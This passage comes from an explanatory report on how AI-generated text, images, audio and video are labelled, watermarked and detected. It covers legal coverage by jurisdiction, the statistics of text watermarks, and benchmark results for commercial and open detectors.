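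State laws also vary in the media they cover. Texas's 2019 law on election deepfakes applied only to "deep fake video", while a 2023 Minnesota law on election and intimate deepfakes also covers photographs and sound recordings. California's SB 942, which requires large AI companies to mark their output and offer a detection tool, covers images, audio and video but not text.

### Provenance records, public checks and platform labels

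Voluntary tools generally focus more on media than on text. The C2PA standard for signed metadata works with common image, audio and video formats and can also attach a record to a PDF, but its backers promote it mainly for media. C2PA's *A New Implementation Guide for Content Credentials* (July 2026) introduces the problem of AI content by citing photorealistic images, synthetic audio and convincing video.

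Industry adoption has followed a similar pattern. CMS INDUSLAW lists Adobe, OpenAI's ChatGPT and Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service among those using C2PA, with ChatGPT and Azure using it specifically for generated images. Anyone can inspect a file's C2PA record with a free online checker, but the checker doesn't work on answers in ChatGPT's chat window because they aren't files.

Google's watermark, SynthID, has versions for images, audio, video and text. In May 2025 Google announced SynthID Detector, a portal that could check all four, but opened it first to a waiting list of testers such as journalists and researchers. Google also offers ordinary users a simpler check in its Gemini app. Google could already watermark text when this check launched in November 2025, but the check covered only images at first. Video followed the next month and audio in early 2026.

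OpenAI tried a different approach for text, releasing a free detector for AI-written passages in January 2023. It withdrew the tool that July because of its low accuracy. This is the clearest case of a company ending public coverage of a type of content because it was too hard to check.

Western social media platforms also focused their labelling rules on realistic media. In 2024 Meta began requiring users to disclose photorealistic video and realistic-sounding audio made or altered with AI. It didn't require disclosure for images, but it labelled them when it found industry-standard signs of AI. YouTube's disclosure rule, introduced in March 2024, applied to realistic synthetic content and expressly exempted the use of AI to write scripts. A creator could therefore read an AI-written falsehood to the camera without disclosing the use of AI, but had to disclose using a cloned voice to deliver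 it.

Chinese platforms can't limit their labels to images, audio and video, because the Measures require them to label declared or suspected AI text too. Weibo and Facebook differ here because of the law rather than the available technology, since neither platform can reliably recognise a short pasted comment as AI-generated.

### Coverage by modality

In the table, "required" means a law or platform rule imposes a duty to label, mark, disclose or remove at least some content of that kind. "Optional" means a company or user can choose to use the tool. "Absent" means no specific duty or function exists. The EU row combines the AI Act with the Code of Practice, and the Meta row describes the rule as it was introduced in 2024.

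| Jurisdiction or tool | Image | Audio | Video | Text | Code | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Required | Required | Required | Required, but no mark for free-form text under 200 tokens | Absent | Absent |
| China | Required | Required | Required | Required | Unclear; no method in the standard | Absent; guidance planned |
| India | Required if realistic | Required if realistic | Required if realistic | Absent | Absent | Absent |
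| South Korea | Required | Required | Required | Required, with a less prominent label allowed | Unclear; "other outputs" are covered | Absent |
| US TAKE IT DOWN Act | Required (removal of intimate content) | Absent | Required (removal of intimate content) | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| California SB 942 | Required | Required | Required | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| C2PA | Optional | Optional | Optional | Optional in PDFs | Absent | Absent |
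| Google's SynthID tools | Optional | Optional | Optional | Optional | Absent | Absent |
| Meta's disclosure rule | Optional | Required if realistic | Required if realistic | Absent | Absent | Absent |

The gap in coverage is most consistent for code and agent actions, which no row of the table clearly covers. Coverage of text varies by jurisdiction. India, the TAKE IT DOWN Act and California leave text out entirely, and South Korea accepts a weaker notice for it. China is the strongest counterexample, because its visible-label requirement for text took effect on the same day as the one for images and applies to text of any length.

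In China, the legal duty to label text is nearly the same as the duty to label pictures, but text is easier to separate from its label. A label in the corner of a picture stays there when someone saves or reposts the picture. A comment can lose its label when someone copies the words, so the next reader is less likely to see it.

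## Why text is harder to watermark than images

A colour photograph of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels consists of three million numbers, one each for the red, green and blue in every pixel. Each number ranges from 0 to 255, and nobody would notice if they all moved up or down by one. An image watermark can therefore spread a faint pattern across the whole picture by making small changes to these numbers.

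The forty-word comment about the reservoir has only about 53 tokens, and a token can't change by an invisible amount. Any change replaces it with a different token, which usually means a different word. A watermark can use only the places where another word would work as well, such as where the water's taste could be called either "odd" or "strange".

### How a green list works

A language model writes one token at a time. It gives every token in its vocabulary a score, converts the scores into probabilities and draws a token at random. The watermark that Kirchenbauer and colleagues (2023) proposed in *A Watermark for Large Language Models* changes the scores just before the draw:

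1. Software combines a secret key with the preceding token and uses the result to split the vocabulary at random into a green list and a red list. The split changes from one position to the next, because the preceding token changes.
2. The software adds a fixed bonus to the score of every green token.
3. The model draws its token as usual, but is now more likely to draw a green one.

Anyone with the key can repeat the splits and count the green tokens without access to the model. If the two lists are the same size, about half of the tokens in a comment written by a person will be green by chance, while a watermarked comment will have more.

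A bonus of 2, for example, multiplies the odds of a green token by about seven. A model that gave a green token and a red one equal probability then picks the green one 88% of the time. But if it gave the red token a probability of 99.9%, it still picks that token more than 99% of the time, so the watermark rarely forces a mistake.

Kirchenbauer and colleagues also considered a stricter version that bans red tokens. A tester could detect this watermark in any passage of 16 tokens or more, but the model couldn't finish "2 + 2 =" with "4" if "4" was red.

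### How long a text has to be

To decide whether a text is watermarked, the tester compares the number of green tokens with the number that chance would produce. Suppose the text has T tokens and the green list makes up a share g of the vocabulary. Without a watermark, the tester expects gT green tokens, with a standard deviation (the typical size of a chance difference) of √(Tg(1 − g)). The score is the number of standard deviations by which the count exceeds that expectation:

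z = (green tokens − gT) / √(Tg(1 − g))

Kirchenbauer and colleagues use a threshold of 4. In theory, text without the watermark scores higher than that only about 3 times in 100,000.

A simplified model shows how long a watermarked text has to be to reach the threshold. Suppose that a share h of the tokens are free, meaning that the model could easily have chosen others, and that these are green with probability p. The remaining tokens are forced, so they are green only at the base rate g. The expected number of green tokens is then hpT + (1 − h)gT. Subtracting gT leaves h(p − g)T, and dividing by the standard deviation gives the expected score:

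z = h(p − g)√T / √(g(1 − g))

If half the vocabulary is green and free tokens are green 90% of the time, this becomes z = 0.8h√T, which reaches 4 when T = 25/h². Scores vary around this average, so only about half of watermarked passages of that length pass the threshold. The last column of the table allows for this variation.

| Share of tokens that are free | Tokens for an average score of 4 | Tokens for about 95% of passages to score above 4 |
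|---|---|---|
| All | 25 | 39 |
| Half | 100 | 180 |
| One-fifth | 625 | 1,200 |

The required length is inversely proportional to the square of h, so a text with half as much freedom must be four times as long. So no single minimum can suit every kind of writing. In this model, the EU code's threshold of 200 tokens would be enough for text in which half the tokens are free, but far too low if only a fifth are.

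The threshold also reflects concern about quality. Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting of the code, said that watermarking harms quality only in very short texts and that the drafters had discussed the 200-token figure with major AI companies (Uuk, 2026, *The Watermarking Era*). A company could mark shorter texts by pushing the model harder towards green words, but some of those words would be worse choices. Even if half the tokens are free and all of those are green, the average score reaches 4 only at 64 tokens, which is longer than the reservoir comment.

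A tester could instead accept more false alarms. At a false positive rate of 1%, the threshold falls from 4 to about 2.3, and with the model above, the test would catch roughly three-quarters of watermarked comments the length of the reservoir one. But a news site that received 10,000 human comments a day would wrongly flag about 100 of them, so a short comment can carry some evidence of its origin but not enough to act on at that scale.

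A similar calculation gives a very different result for the photograph. Suppose the key assigns a plus or a minus to each of the photograph's three million numbers, and a simple watermark moves every number one step in that direction. The tester takes each number's distance from the average, then adds those marked plus and subtracts those marked minus. If the distances are typically about 50, the expected score is √3,000,000 / 50, or about 35.

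Cropping away nine-tenths of the picture reduces the score to 11, still far above 4, as long as the tester can line up the remaining piece with the pattern. By comparison, a 1,000-token article in which half the tokens are free scores about 13 on average, and an extract a tenth as long scores 4. Modern image watermarks are more elaborate, and many use trained neural networks to hide and recover a message, but they have just as many numbers to work with.

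### Entropy

The share of free tokens is a rough measure of entropy. The entropy of a single step is H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, where pᵢ is the probability of each possible token and Σ means summing over all of them. A choice between two equally likely words has an entropy of 1 bit. If the model gives one word a 99% probability and another 1%, the entropy is only about 0.08 bits, so there is almost no randomness for a watermark to use.

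Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of naming Isaac Newton's most famous work. After "Principia", the only correct next word is "Mathematica", so the watermark has no effect there. Similarly, if Claude corrects only the grammar and punctuation in someone's essay, the watermark can affect only those corrections, and there may be too few of them to make it detectable.

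*Claude's Text Watermarking, Explained* (Every, 2026) gives an example paragraph of 55 words, eight of which could easily have been different. Seven of those eight match the key in the watermarked version, compared with four in the ordinary version. Seven matches out of eight is not conclusive, because a fair coin comes up heads at least seven times in eight tosses about 3.5% of the time.

The tester may also not know which eight words were free, and counting the other 47 dilutes the evidence. At these rates, a text would need roughly 1,300 words to reach an average score of 4 if the detector counted every word equally, but only about 200 if it counted just the free words. Researchers have therefore designed detectors that give more weight to high-entropy tokens, although these detectors first have to estimate how much choice the model had.

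Source code is particularly hard to watermark because so much of it has to be exact, as Tsur, Long and colleagues (2025) note in *HeavyWater and SimplexWater*.

### Watermarks that don't change the odds

The green list makes some words more common than they would otherwise be. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist then working at OpenAI, proposed a watermark in 2022 that avoids this. It leaves the model's probabilities unchanged and changes only the source of the random numbers used to choose between words.

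Suppose a model gives "overcast" a probability of 60% and "grey" 40%. Ordinary software might draw a random number between 0 and 1 and choose "overcast" if it is below 0.6. Watermarking software can instead calculate the number from the key and the preceding words. Averaged over all possible keys, "overcast" still appears 60% of the time. Someone with the key can recalculate the numbers and check whether the words fit them better than chance would explain. Aaronson's method, known as Gumbel-max, gives every candidate word its own number, but the principle is the same.

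The average hides a drawback. A company normally uses one key for everything, and with the same key and the same preceding words, the model makes the same choice each time. Identical prompts can therefore produce identical answers. Some later watermarks address this by switching at random between two keys.

Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text, which belongs to the same family, chooses each token through a tournament. The model draws several candidate tokens from its normal probabilities, and the key and the preceding tokens determine each candidate's score. The candidates compete in pairs over several rounds, with new scores each round, and the winner goes into the text. In the version designed to preserve quality, the tournament favours no token on average, because both candidates in a pair are equally likely to get the higher score. A tester with the key checks whether a text's tokens have unusually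 high scores.

The team published the method in *Nature* in October 2024. According to Nature Asia, it has two modes, one that strengthens the watermark but somewhat reduces quality and another that preserves quality. Google had tested the quality-preserving mode on about 20 million responses in live conversations with its Gemini chatbot. According to Anthropic, users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings did not differ statistically significantly between watermarked and ordinary answers. In a separate controlled study, people who compared answers side by side saw no difference in quality.

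This is good evidence that readers don't notice the watermark, but it hasn't ended the complaints. *Watermarks Without Verification* (2026) groups users' objections to Claude's watermark into four claims: it makes the writing worse, it secretly identifies people, it is so easy to remove that it is useless, and it is so hard to remove that nobody can escape it. Each of the last two may be true of some texts, though they can't both be true of the same text. Anyone with the key can easily detect the watermark in a long answer copied unchanged, but a few changes can hide it in a short answer.

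### Detection in long, unedited text

When the text is long, watermarks in text and images perform almost equally well. In *Are AI Watermarks Valid?*, Dao, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested seven text detectors and three image watermarks with a target false positive rate of 1%. They tried 1,000 keys for each and measured false alarms on up to 10,000 samples from each of 20 public datasets. The table shows some of their results. The detection columns use text passages of 1,000 tokens, and the last column gives the result for each watermark's worst dataset.

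| Watermark | Content | AI content found at the 1% target | AI content found at a stricter threshold | Keys with a false positive rate above 1.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green list | Text | 99.8% | 99.3% | 14.7% |
| Gumbel-max | Text | 98.6% | 95.3% | 14.7% |
| SynthID-Text, simpler detector | Text | 97.8% | 93.4% | 5.1% |
| textGrain (OpenAI) | Text | 99.9% | 99.9% | 4.5% |
| Tree-Ring | Image | 100.0% | 99.9% | 4.8% |
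| Stable Signature | Image | 100.0% | 99.9% | 11.9% |
| VideoSeal | Image | 100.0% | 100.0% | 4.3% |

The text watermarks missed at most about 2% of AI passages at the 1% target, and the image watermarks missed almost nothing. Results for the text watermarks differ partly because the researchers generated the passages with different language models. OpenAI hasn't released its detector, so the researchers also had to rebuild it from its technical report.

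False alarms were a problem for both kinds of content. Designers often calculate the false positive rate as an average over all possible keys, but a company uses only one. Dao and colleagues give an example in which 90% of keys never flag human writing and the other 10% wrongly flag a tenth of it. The average rate is 1%, but a company using one of the worse keys has a rate of 10%. Keys can differ this way because human writing is repetitive. If a key's green list happens to include the words that most often follow "the", a lot of ordinary prose will look watermarked.

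The researchers found a much larger error in SynthID-Text's more advanced detector, which they believe is the version used in practice. It has no theoretical false positive rate, so its operators have to set the threshold using samples of unwatermarked text. When the researchers set the threshold using ordinary web text, the detector worked well on more web text but wrongly flagged over a third of unwatermarked Python code, on average. They couldn't confirm exactly how Google or Anthropic sets the threshold for its own detector.

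For the other watermarks, the researchers recommend requiring much stronger evidence by lowering the threshold from a nominal 1% to 0.0025%. With this change, no key produced excessive false alarms in any dataset. The detection rate for image watermarks hardly changed, but the rate for some text watermarks fell by three to ten percentage points, and by more in shorter passages. A text watermark can therefore be almost as dependable as an image watermark, but only in a long passage.

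### After editing, rewriting and translation

OpenAI's own tests of textGrain, also at a 1% target, covered shorter passages. *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the detector found the watermark in about 80% of 200-token passages on psychology and 95% of 400-token ones. Detection was "substantially lower" for mathematics, where the model has less choice of words. The rate fell to 17% when a quarter of the words changed, and the watermark mostly disappeared when someone reworded or translated the text.

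Changing a quarter of the words does so much damage because the detector needs the preceding tokens as well as the key to recalculate what the watermark favoured at each position. textGrain and SynthID-Text both use the four preceding tokens. If a quarter of tokens change at random, the chance that a given token and the four before it all survive is 0.75⁵, or about 24%. The average score falls to the same fraction of its original value, so a text would have to be about 18 times as long to be detected with the same confidence.

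A watermark that used only one preceding token would keep 56% of its score after the same edits. But Dao and colleagues found that using four tokens instead of one removed the unlucky keys on ordinary web text, though not on code. Designers therefore have to choose between fewer false alarms and better survival after editing. The online essay *Is Text Watermarking a lost cause?* similarly concludes from a more general analysis that robustness greatly increases the amount of text a watermark needs.

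Earlier results for the green list were more encouraging. *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2023) found that after people thoroughly paraphrased watermarked text, the watermark was still detectable at about 800 tokens on average, with a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000. People who paraphrase tend to keep some of the original phrases, and these add up in a long text. But 800 tokens is about 600 words, the length of a newspaper article, so the result offers little help with comments and social media posts. It is consistent with OpenAI's figures if most of the passages OpenAI edited were much shorter.

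OpenAI's design, textGrain, also has a drawback. It keeps answers varied with an "entropy budget", which limits how much of the model's choice the key can determine. At each step, textGrain sorts the vocabulary into blocks and uses the key to give each block a set of random scores, arranged in columns. It then picks a column at random and favours the blocks that score highly in it, while staying within the budget.

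Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee (2026), in *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect*, proved that this makes the watermark harder to find after editing than some earlier ones. They considered longer and longer texts of n tokens, in which two things shrink as the text grows:

- the share of tokens that still carry the watermark, in proportion to n⁻ᵃ;
- the model's room for choice, meaning 1 minus the probability of the likeliest token, in proportion to n⁻ᵇ.

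With a fixed number of columns, no test can reliably detect textGrain if a + b is greater than 1/2. For Gumbel-max, the same is true if a + b/2 is greater than 1/2. For example, if a is 0.2 and b is 0.4, Gumbel-max is detectable and textGrain isn't. The two limits are the same when b is zero, so textGrain's disadvantage appears only as the text becomes more predictable.

Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee trace the loss to the fixed number of columns, not to the goal of keeping answers varied. They built a small example watermark that preserves just as much randomness and remains detectable where textGrain does not. Adding columns as the text gets longer also helps, although OpenAI's proposed detector can't take full advantage of them. These results apply to very long texts, so they don't give a detection rate for a 300-word post.

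When another company's system translates a watermarked answer, it chooses every word anew, so none of the word choices that carried the watermark remain. Anthropic says that Claude's translation of a text written by a person carries Claude's watermark. This goes beyond what EU law seems to require, since the Commission counts translation among the edits that may not need marking.

An equivalent test for images is hard to set up, because cropping or compressing an image doesn't correspond to changing a quarter of the words in a text. Compression changes many pixel values slightly and cropping removes some of them, but enough of the watermark can remain to be detected. Rewriting text replaces the word choices that carried the watermark, and people often rewrite text for reasons unrelated to hiding its origin.

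OpenAI lets anyone check for its marks in images and audio, but is restricting its text detector to approved researchers and expert organisations because of "the risk of missed watermarks and false positives".

Image watermarks aren't permanent either. Computer scientists have proved that, under fairly general assumptions, an attacker can remove any watermark from any kind of content without lowering the content's quality.

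In *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Text Content*, an expert study for the European Commission, Puccetti (2026) found another trade-off. Techniques that survive heavy editing tend to be easier to forge, while those hard to forge, such as signed metadata, are easy to remove. He still judged current methods effective, robust and reliable, with a few weaknesses. He finished the study in January 2026, nine months before OpenAI published its results, and his verdict now looks too favourable for short or edited text.

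### Which companies watermark text

Google was the first of the three largest AI companies to watermark its chatbot's text. It announced the method in Google DeepMind's *Watermarking AI-generated text and video with SynthID* (May 2024) and applied it to text from the Gemini app and website.

OpenAI also had a text watermark by 2024 but decided not to release it. According to BTW Media's *OpenAI’s text watermarking method for detecting AI-generated text*, the company worried that people would get around it and that it might disproportionately affect some groups, such as non-native English speakers. God of Prompt, a newsletter that cites reporting by *The Wall Street Journal*, adds concerns about false positives and competition. A company that marks its text when its rivals don't may lose customers even if the watermark works perfectly.

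The EU's AI Act weakened the competitive objection by imposing the same duty on rivals. Anthropic adopted a version of SynthID-Text and promised to mark text from every Claude model launched on or after 2 August 2026. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* says the watermark applies worldwide, in Anthropic's own products and when other companies use Claude through its programming interface. Anthropic had no dependable way to limit the watermark to Europe, and users can't turn it off.

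OpenAI waited until 5 October to announce its plans and took a more cautious approach than Anthropic. *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* calls text watermarking and detection "early technologies with significant limitations". OpenAI said it would add the watermark to eligible text from ChatGPT and its coding assistant, Codex, in the EU over the following weeks. Elsewhere, text from both products remains unmarked by default. Businesses anywhere that build on OpenAI's models can turn the watermark on for some models, but it is off by default.

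An EU reader may therefore come across unmarked ChatGPT text generated in another country. A business that runs a writing service on OpenAI's models can also leave the watermark off, though it may have to mark the text itself if it offers the service in the EU.

In August, Anthropic said it would add the watermark to its older models over the coming months. In November, Dao and colleagues wrote that Gemini and Claude both used SynthID-Text and that OpenAI was still introducing textGrain in the EU. The companies' announcements all came before the EU's 2 December deadline for older models, so they don't show whether every such model met it. They also don't cover open-weight models.

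Someone who wants to check a long anonymous post also needs access to the right detector. Anthropic has promised one that outsiders can use. Puccetti suggests a central service that would pass a text to every participating company's detector, so the person checking it wouldn't have to guess which AI might have written it.

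## How well detectors work when there is no watermark

Without a watermark, a detector has to judge from the content alone. On ordinary AI prose of a few hundred words, the best detectors now make very few mistakes, fewer than published tests show for images and video from the internet. They do much worse when someone has disguised the text, and on a site that receives a million comments, even a low false positive rate wrongly flags many human-written ones.

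### What a text detector measures

The older kind of detector is a statistical test. Software runs the text through a language model and calculates the text's perplexity, which measures how unexpected the words are, given the ones before them. Language models tend to produce likely words, so low perplexity suggests that AI wrote the text. Some tools also measure burstiness, which is how much perplexity varies across the text.

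Developers build a trained classifier by feeding a neural network large numbers of human and AI texts and adjusting it until it can tell them apart. The network can use any regular difference between the two, including differences unrelated to predictability. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation, the commercial detectors Pangram and Originality.ai are trained classifiers, while GPTZero relies on perplexity and burstiness.

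Both kinds of detector give each text a score. A common measure of how well the scores separate AI from human writing is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). The curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold changes. The area equals the probability that a randomly chosen AI text scores higher than a randomly chosen human one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. Because the AUROC covers every threshold, a detector with a good AUROC can still perform poorly at the very low false positive rates needed to accuse someone of using AI.

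By this measure, some statistical tests do worse on text from newer AI models. *Humanized but Still True?* (2026) measured how well two of them, Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT, told human passages from AI rewrites, and they scored 0.54 and 0.57. On rewrites from 2026 models, they scored 0.37 and 0.39, which means they usually rated the AI version as more human.

### A limit on every detector, and the reply

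Sadasivan and colleagues proved in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023) that the difference between AI and human writing limits how well any detector can work. They measured this difference by the total variation distance, V, which is the largest difference in how often AI texts and human texts have the same property, across every property a text might have. V is 0 if the two kinds of writing are statistically identical and 1 if they never overlap.

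"This detector flags it" is itself a property of a text, so a detector's true positive rate can't exceed its false positive rate by more than V. Nor can it exceed 1. The best possible curve therefore starts at V, rises in step with the false positive rate until it reaches 1, and stays there. The area under that curve gives the limit, which *Decoding the AI Pen* (2024) prints as:

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + V − V²/2

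If V is 0.2, the AUROC is at most 0.68, and a detector with a 1% false positive rate could catch at most 21% of AI texts.

Sadasivan and colleagues estimated V for several language models and found that it fell as the models became more advanced. They noted that a watermark can raise V because it is designed to make AI text differ from human text.

Chakraborty and colleagues (2023) replied in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* that the limit depends on how much text the detector sees. Unless V is zero, it approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of samples from the same source grows. Suppose a phrase appears in 60% of an AI's comments and 40% of people's. For one comment, V is 0.2. Counting the phrase across 25 independent comments from one account raises V to about 0.69 and the limit on the AUROC to 0.95. With 100 comments, V is about 0.96.

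A longer text helps in a similar way, though its sentences are less independent of each other than separate comments are. The reply helps little with a single forty-word comment about the reservoir. The copies that the script posts from dozens of accounts don't help either, because identical copies contain no new evidence. If an AI had written a fresh comment for each account, an investigator could pool the comments, but only after finding out that the accounts belonged together.

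The inequality also means that a detector's results set a lower bound on V. If a detector catches 97% of AI texts and flags almost no human ones, V must be at least about 0.97 for the kinds of text in that test. Good detector results are therefore direct evidence that AI prose still differs greatly from human prose.

### From early failures to near-perfect scores

Early text detectors performed poorly. OpenAI withdrew its own inaccurate detector in 2023, and that same year Liang and colleagues found that detectors often mistook English essays by non-native speakers for AI writing. Writers with smaller vocabularies tend to use more predictable words, which perplexity tests treat as a sign of AI. A low average false positive rate doesn't rule out this bias, because the errors may fall mostly on one group.

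RAID, a large benchmark that Dugan and colleagues published in 2024, includes human-written research abstracts, Wikipedia pages, Reddit posts and news. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) tested Pangram and GPTZero on 200 of RAID's human texts, and neither detector flagged any as AI-written. The benchmark's AI texts came from older models, so the researchers generated new ones, and both detectors identified them all. But 200 human texts are too few to establish a very low error rate. A detector that wrongly flags 1.5% of human writing would still have about a one in twenty chance of making no mistakes on a sample that size.

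Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, ran a larger test. They collected 1,992 passages that people had written before 2020, ranging from Amazon reviews of about 80 words to novel excerpts of about 970. Four models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4, each wrote a counterpart to every passage. For each detector and genre, the researchers chose the threshold that gave the largest gap between the true and false positive rates. They used the same passages to choose the thresholds and to score the detectors, which makes every detector look better than it would on new passages.

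With these thresholds, Pangram wrongly flagged less than 1% of human passages in every genre and missed at most 2% of AI ones. GPTZero and Originality.ai wrongly flagged up to 2.4% and missed up to 7%. RoBERTa, an open classifier trained on the output of the much older GPT-2, wrongly flagged 31% to 78% of human passages.

The choice of threshold mattered more for some detectors than for others. With a fixed threshold of 0.5, Pangram flagged no human passages and missed between 1.3% and 2.7% of AI ones, depending on which model wrote them. Originality.ai missed 37% of Claude Opus 4's passages at that threshold. An organisation that leaves a detector on a standard setting may therefore get much worse results than the published ones.

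Jabarian and Imas suggest that an organisation first decide how many false alarms it can tolerate, then set the detector's threshold to match. Pangram was the only detector to meet a limit of 0.5% without missing many more AI passages. They also tried a limit of 0.01%, or one false alarm per 10,000 human passages, but their 1,992 human passages are too few to test it.

They looked separately at passages under 50 words. Pangram wrongly flagged between 0% and 2.5% of the human passages, depending on genre, and usually missed less than 7% of the AI ones. The highest miss rate was 22%, for news by Claude Opus 4, though the fractions suggest this was two passages out of nine. So a detector may be more likely than a watermark to recognise the reservoir comment. But because it can wrongly flag up to 2.5% of human passages, a flag could justify a closer look at the account but not a ban.

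### Newer models and disguised text

General-purpose chatbots can now do the same job as specialised detectors. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave them 36,427 documents averaging about 750 words, drawn from 24 public datasets. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97% of the fully AI-written texts and wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human texts in English. Pangram 4.1 also caught 97% and flagged none of the human texts. One of the researchers works for Pangram, but the Gemini result doesn't favour the company.

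The models may have seen some of these public texts in training, so the researchers also tried 200 stories from after the models' training cutoffs. Accuracy on these was at most 3.4% lower than on the older fiction.

The chatbots could often also tell which company's AI had written a text. Claude Opus 5.5 named the right developer for 98% of texts from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, but for only 20% of those from eight other developers. Claude Opus 5.5 and two other detectors each attributed at least 89% of texts by Moonshot's Kimi K3 to Claude, possibly because Moonshot trained Kimi on Claude's output. An inspector could use these attributions to decide which company to ask for its logs, but not to prove that the company's system wrote the text.

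The method also threatens the privacy of human writers. With a similar prompt, Claude Fable 5.2 correctly identified who wrote 55% of about 15,000 confidential peer reviews. A website that uses a chatbot to check comments for AI-written text could end up identifying anonymous commenters.

Detectors are less accurate when a model imitates a particular person. In June 2026, Epoch AI tested three detectors on passages of about 500 words. Of 495 human passages by 99 established writers, all from before 2022, Pangram and GPTZero flagged none as AI-written, and Originality.ai flagged 19, mostly fiction. When AI models wrote from only a short, ordinary prompt, each detector missed at most two of 297 passages.

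The researchers then showed each model five passages by a real author and asked it to write in that style. Pangram missed 10% of these imitations, GPTZero 11% and Originality.ai 18%. Scientific writing was the hardest to detect, and Pangram missed 16 of 33 scientific passages by Gemini 3.1 Pro. Epoch AI counted a verdict of "mixed" as a miss. Counting it as a catch would lower Pangram's overall miss rate to 6%. Anyone with a few writing samples can try this, so a clean result doesn't prove that a person wrote a scientific text.

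Detectors also miss much of the AI-written text in mathematics and in languages other than English. In *SnapJudge* (2026), Pangram 4 caught 66% of AI-written mathematical text at a false positive rate of 0.1%. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026), it caught 71% of AI text in languages other than English, and an open detector caught 36%. The same study ran both detectors on 20,100 older web pages to measure false alarms. Pangram flagged two and the open detector flagged 1,593. A researcher could use Pangram to estimate how much of the English-language web is AI-written, but estimates for other languages would need a large correction for missed text.

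Text that a person wrote and an AI edited raises a different problem, because people disagree about whether it counts as AI text. Some of the datasets that Desai and colleagues used count a text as AI prose even if the AI changed only about 2% of its words. Pangram ignores edits below a certain amount. Lawmakers also differ on this.

In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026), researchers had an AI lightly edit research abstracts from 2013 to 2015, which people must have written. Pangram flagged 64% of the edited abstracts and GPTZero flagged 38%. A university that lets students correct their grammar with AI couldn't fairly use these flags as proof of cheating.

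Studies have found conflicting results on how well detectors catch AI text that has been through a "humanizer", a tool that rewrites it to look human. Jabarian and Imas ran their AI passages through one called StealthGPT. Pangram still caught nearly all the longer passages, while GPTZero missed around half or more in most genres. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* found that the detectors it tested missed more than 96% of humanized text. The studies used different texts and tools, so neither result is a general rate, but the 96% figure is high enough that an unflagged essay can't be assumed to be human-written.

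Even good detectors can disagree about real documents. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) reports that GPTZero labelled as human 108 of 500 articles that Pangram had labelled AI-written. It isn't clear which detector was right, because the researchers didn't know how the journalists had written the articles. An editor could use such a flag as a reason to ask the journalist, but not as proof that AI wrote the article.

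### Images, audio and video from the internet

Detectors for other media that do well in the laboratory have often done badly elsewhere. For *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, Chandra, Lee and colleagues (2025) collected 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images that people had flagged as possible fakes during 2024. Most came from social media or from a free checking service used by journalists. They then used this material to test open detectors that had scored close to 1 on older academic datasets.

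The researchers calculated that AUROC fell on average by 50% for video, 48% for audio and 45% for images. The video scores they list give a drop closer to 41%, but the conclusion is the same. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance, so a detector that loses almost half of a near-perfect score is close to guessing.

Commercial detectors did better, with the best reaching an accuracy of 78% for video, 89% for audio and 82% for images. The audio figure may be too high, because the researchers had used commercial detectors to help label some of the recordings. Retraining on part of the new material raised the best open audio detector to 86% and the best open video detector to 75%, so outdated training data caused much of the failure.

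More recent tests show the same gap for images. *WildAIGC-Bench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains 600 AI-generated or AI-edited images, found by following news events and online claims, and 638 real photographs of similar subjects. Human reviewers checked the evidence for each fake, such as an admission by its creator or the original photograph. In one case, someone used AI to remove two parked vehicles from a photograph, leaving most of its pixels genuine, and submitted it as proof of clearing a fire hazard.

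The ten specialised visual detectors caught 28% of the AI images on average and wrongly flagged 12% of the real ones. One of them had averaged 95% accuracy on eight other benchmarks but scored 61% here, with real and fake images weighted equally. General-purpose AI models did better. The best, Gemini 3.8 Flash, caught 60% of the AI images and wrongly flagged 1.6% of the real ones. The test didn't include commercial image detectors, which led in *VendorBench-100* (2026), a comparison of 36 systems on 100 difficult images.

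General-purpose models can also use information about events. Kimi K3 rejected a picture of the Hollywood sign on fire partly because the sign had survived the wildfire. This checks the story more than the picture, so it wouldn't help with the photograph of dead fish if nobody had written about that reservoir.

Suppose a newsroom receives equal numbers of AI-made and real photographs and uses a detector with Gemini's error rates. About 97% of the pictures it flags will be AI-made, but so will 29% of those it doesn't flag. The editor would have good reason to hold back a flagged picture, but would still need to trace the source of an unflagged one before publishing it as authentic.

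Detectors also tend to be less accurate on the output of newer generators. In *Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations* (2026), a detector called B-Free was 99% accurate on images from an early version of Stable Diffusion and 72% accurate on images from OpenAI's newer GPT-Image-2.

For audio, the results depend heavily on the detector. *VoxENES 2026* (Sharma and Wang, 2026) tested eight open detectors on speech from ten recent voice generators. The best detector had an equal error rate of 29%, meaning that at the threshold where the two error rates match, it missed 29% of fakes and flagged 29% of real speech. Its equal error rate was 27% on unprocessed recordings, but 48% when they were saved as compressed MP3 files, which is almost the same as guessing.

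Commercial detectors score far higher than open ones in Podonos' *Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark*, which uses 4,524 English clips of real speech and commercial voice clones. In an early release, four commercial detectors were more than 95% accurate, while nine open ones scored between 48% and 63%. By October 2026 the leaders had made three errors, with a false positive rate of 0.1%, according to *Neural Defend Ranks #1 in Global Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark* (2026), a paper from the winning company. Podonos keeps the correct answers secret, but the clips are public and vendors can submit their own results, so the top scores may partly reflect tuning to this test. A bank that has tested such a system on its own phone recordings could reasonably use it to trigger a second identity check on a suspicious call.

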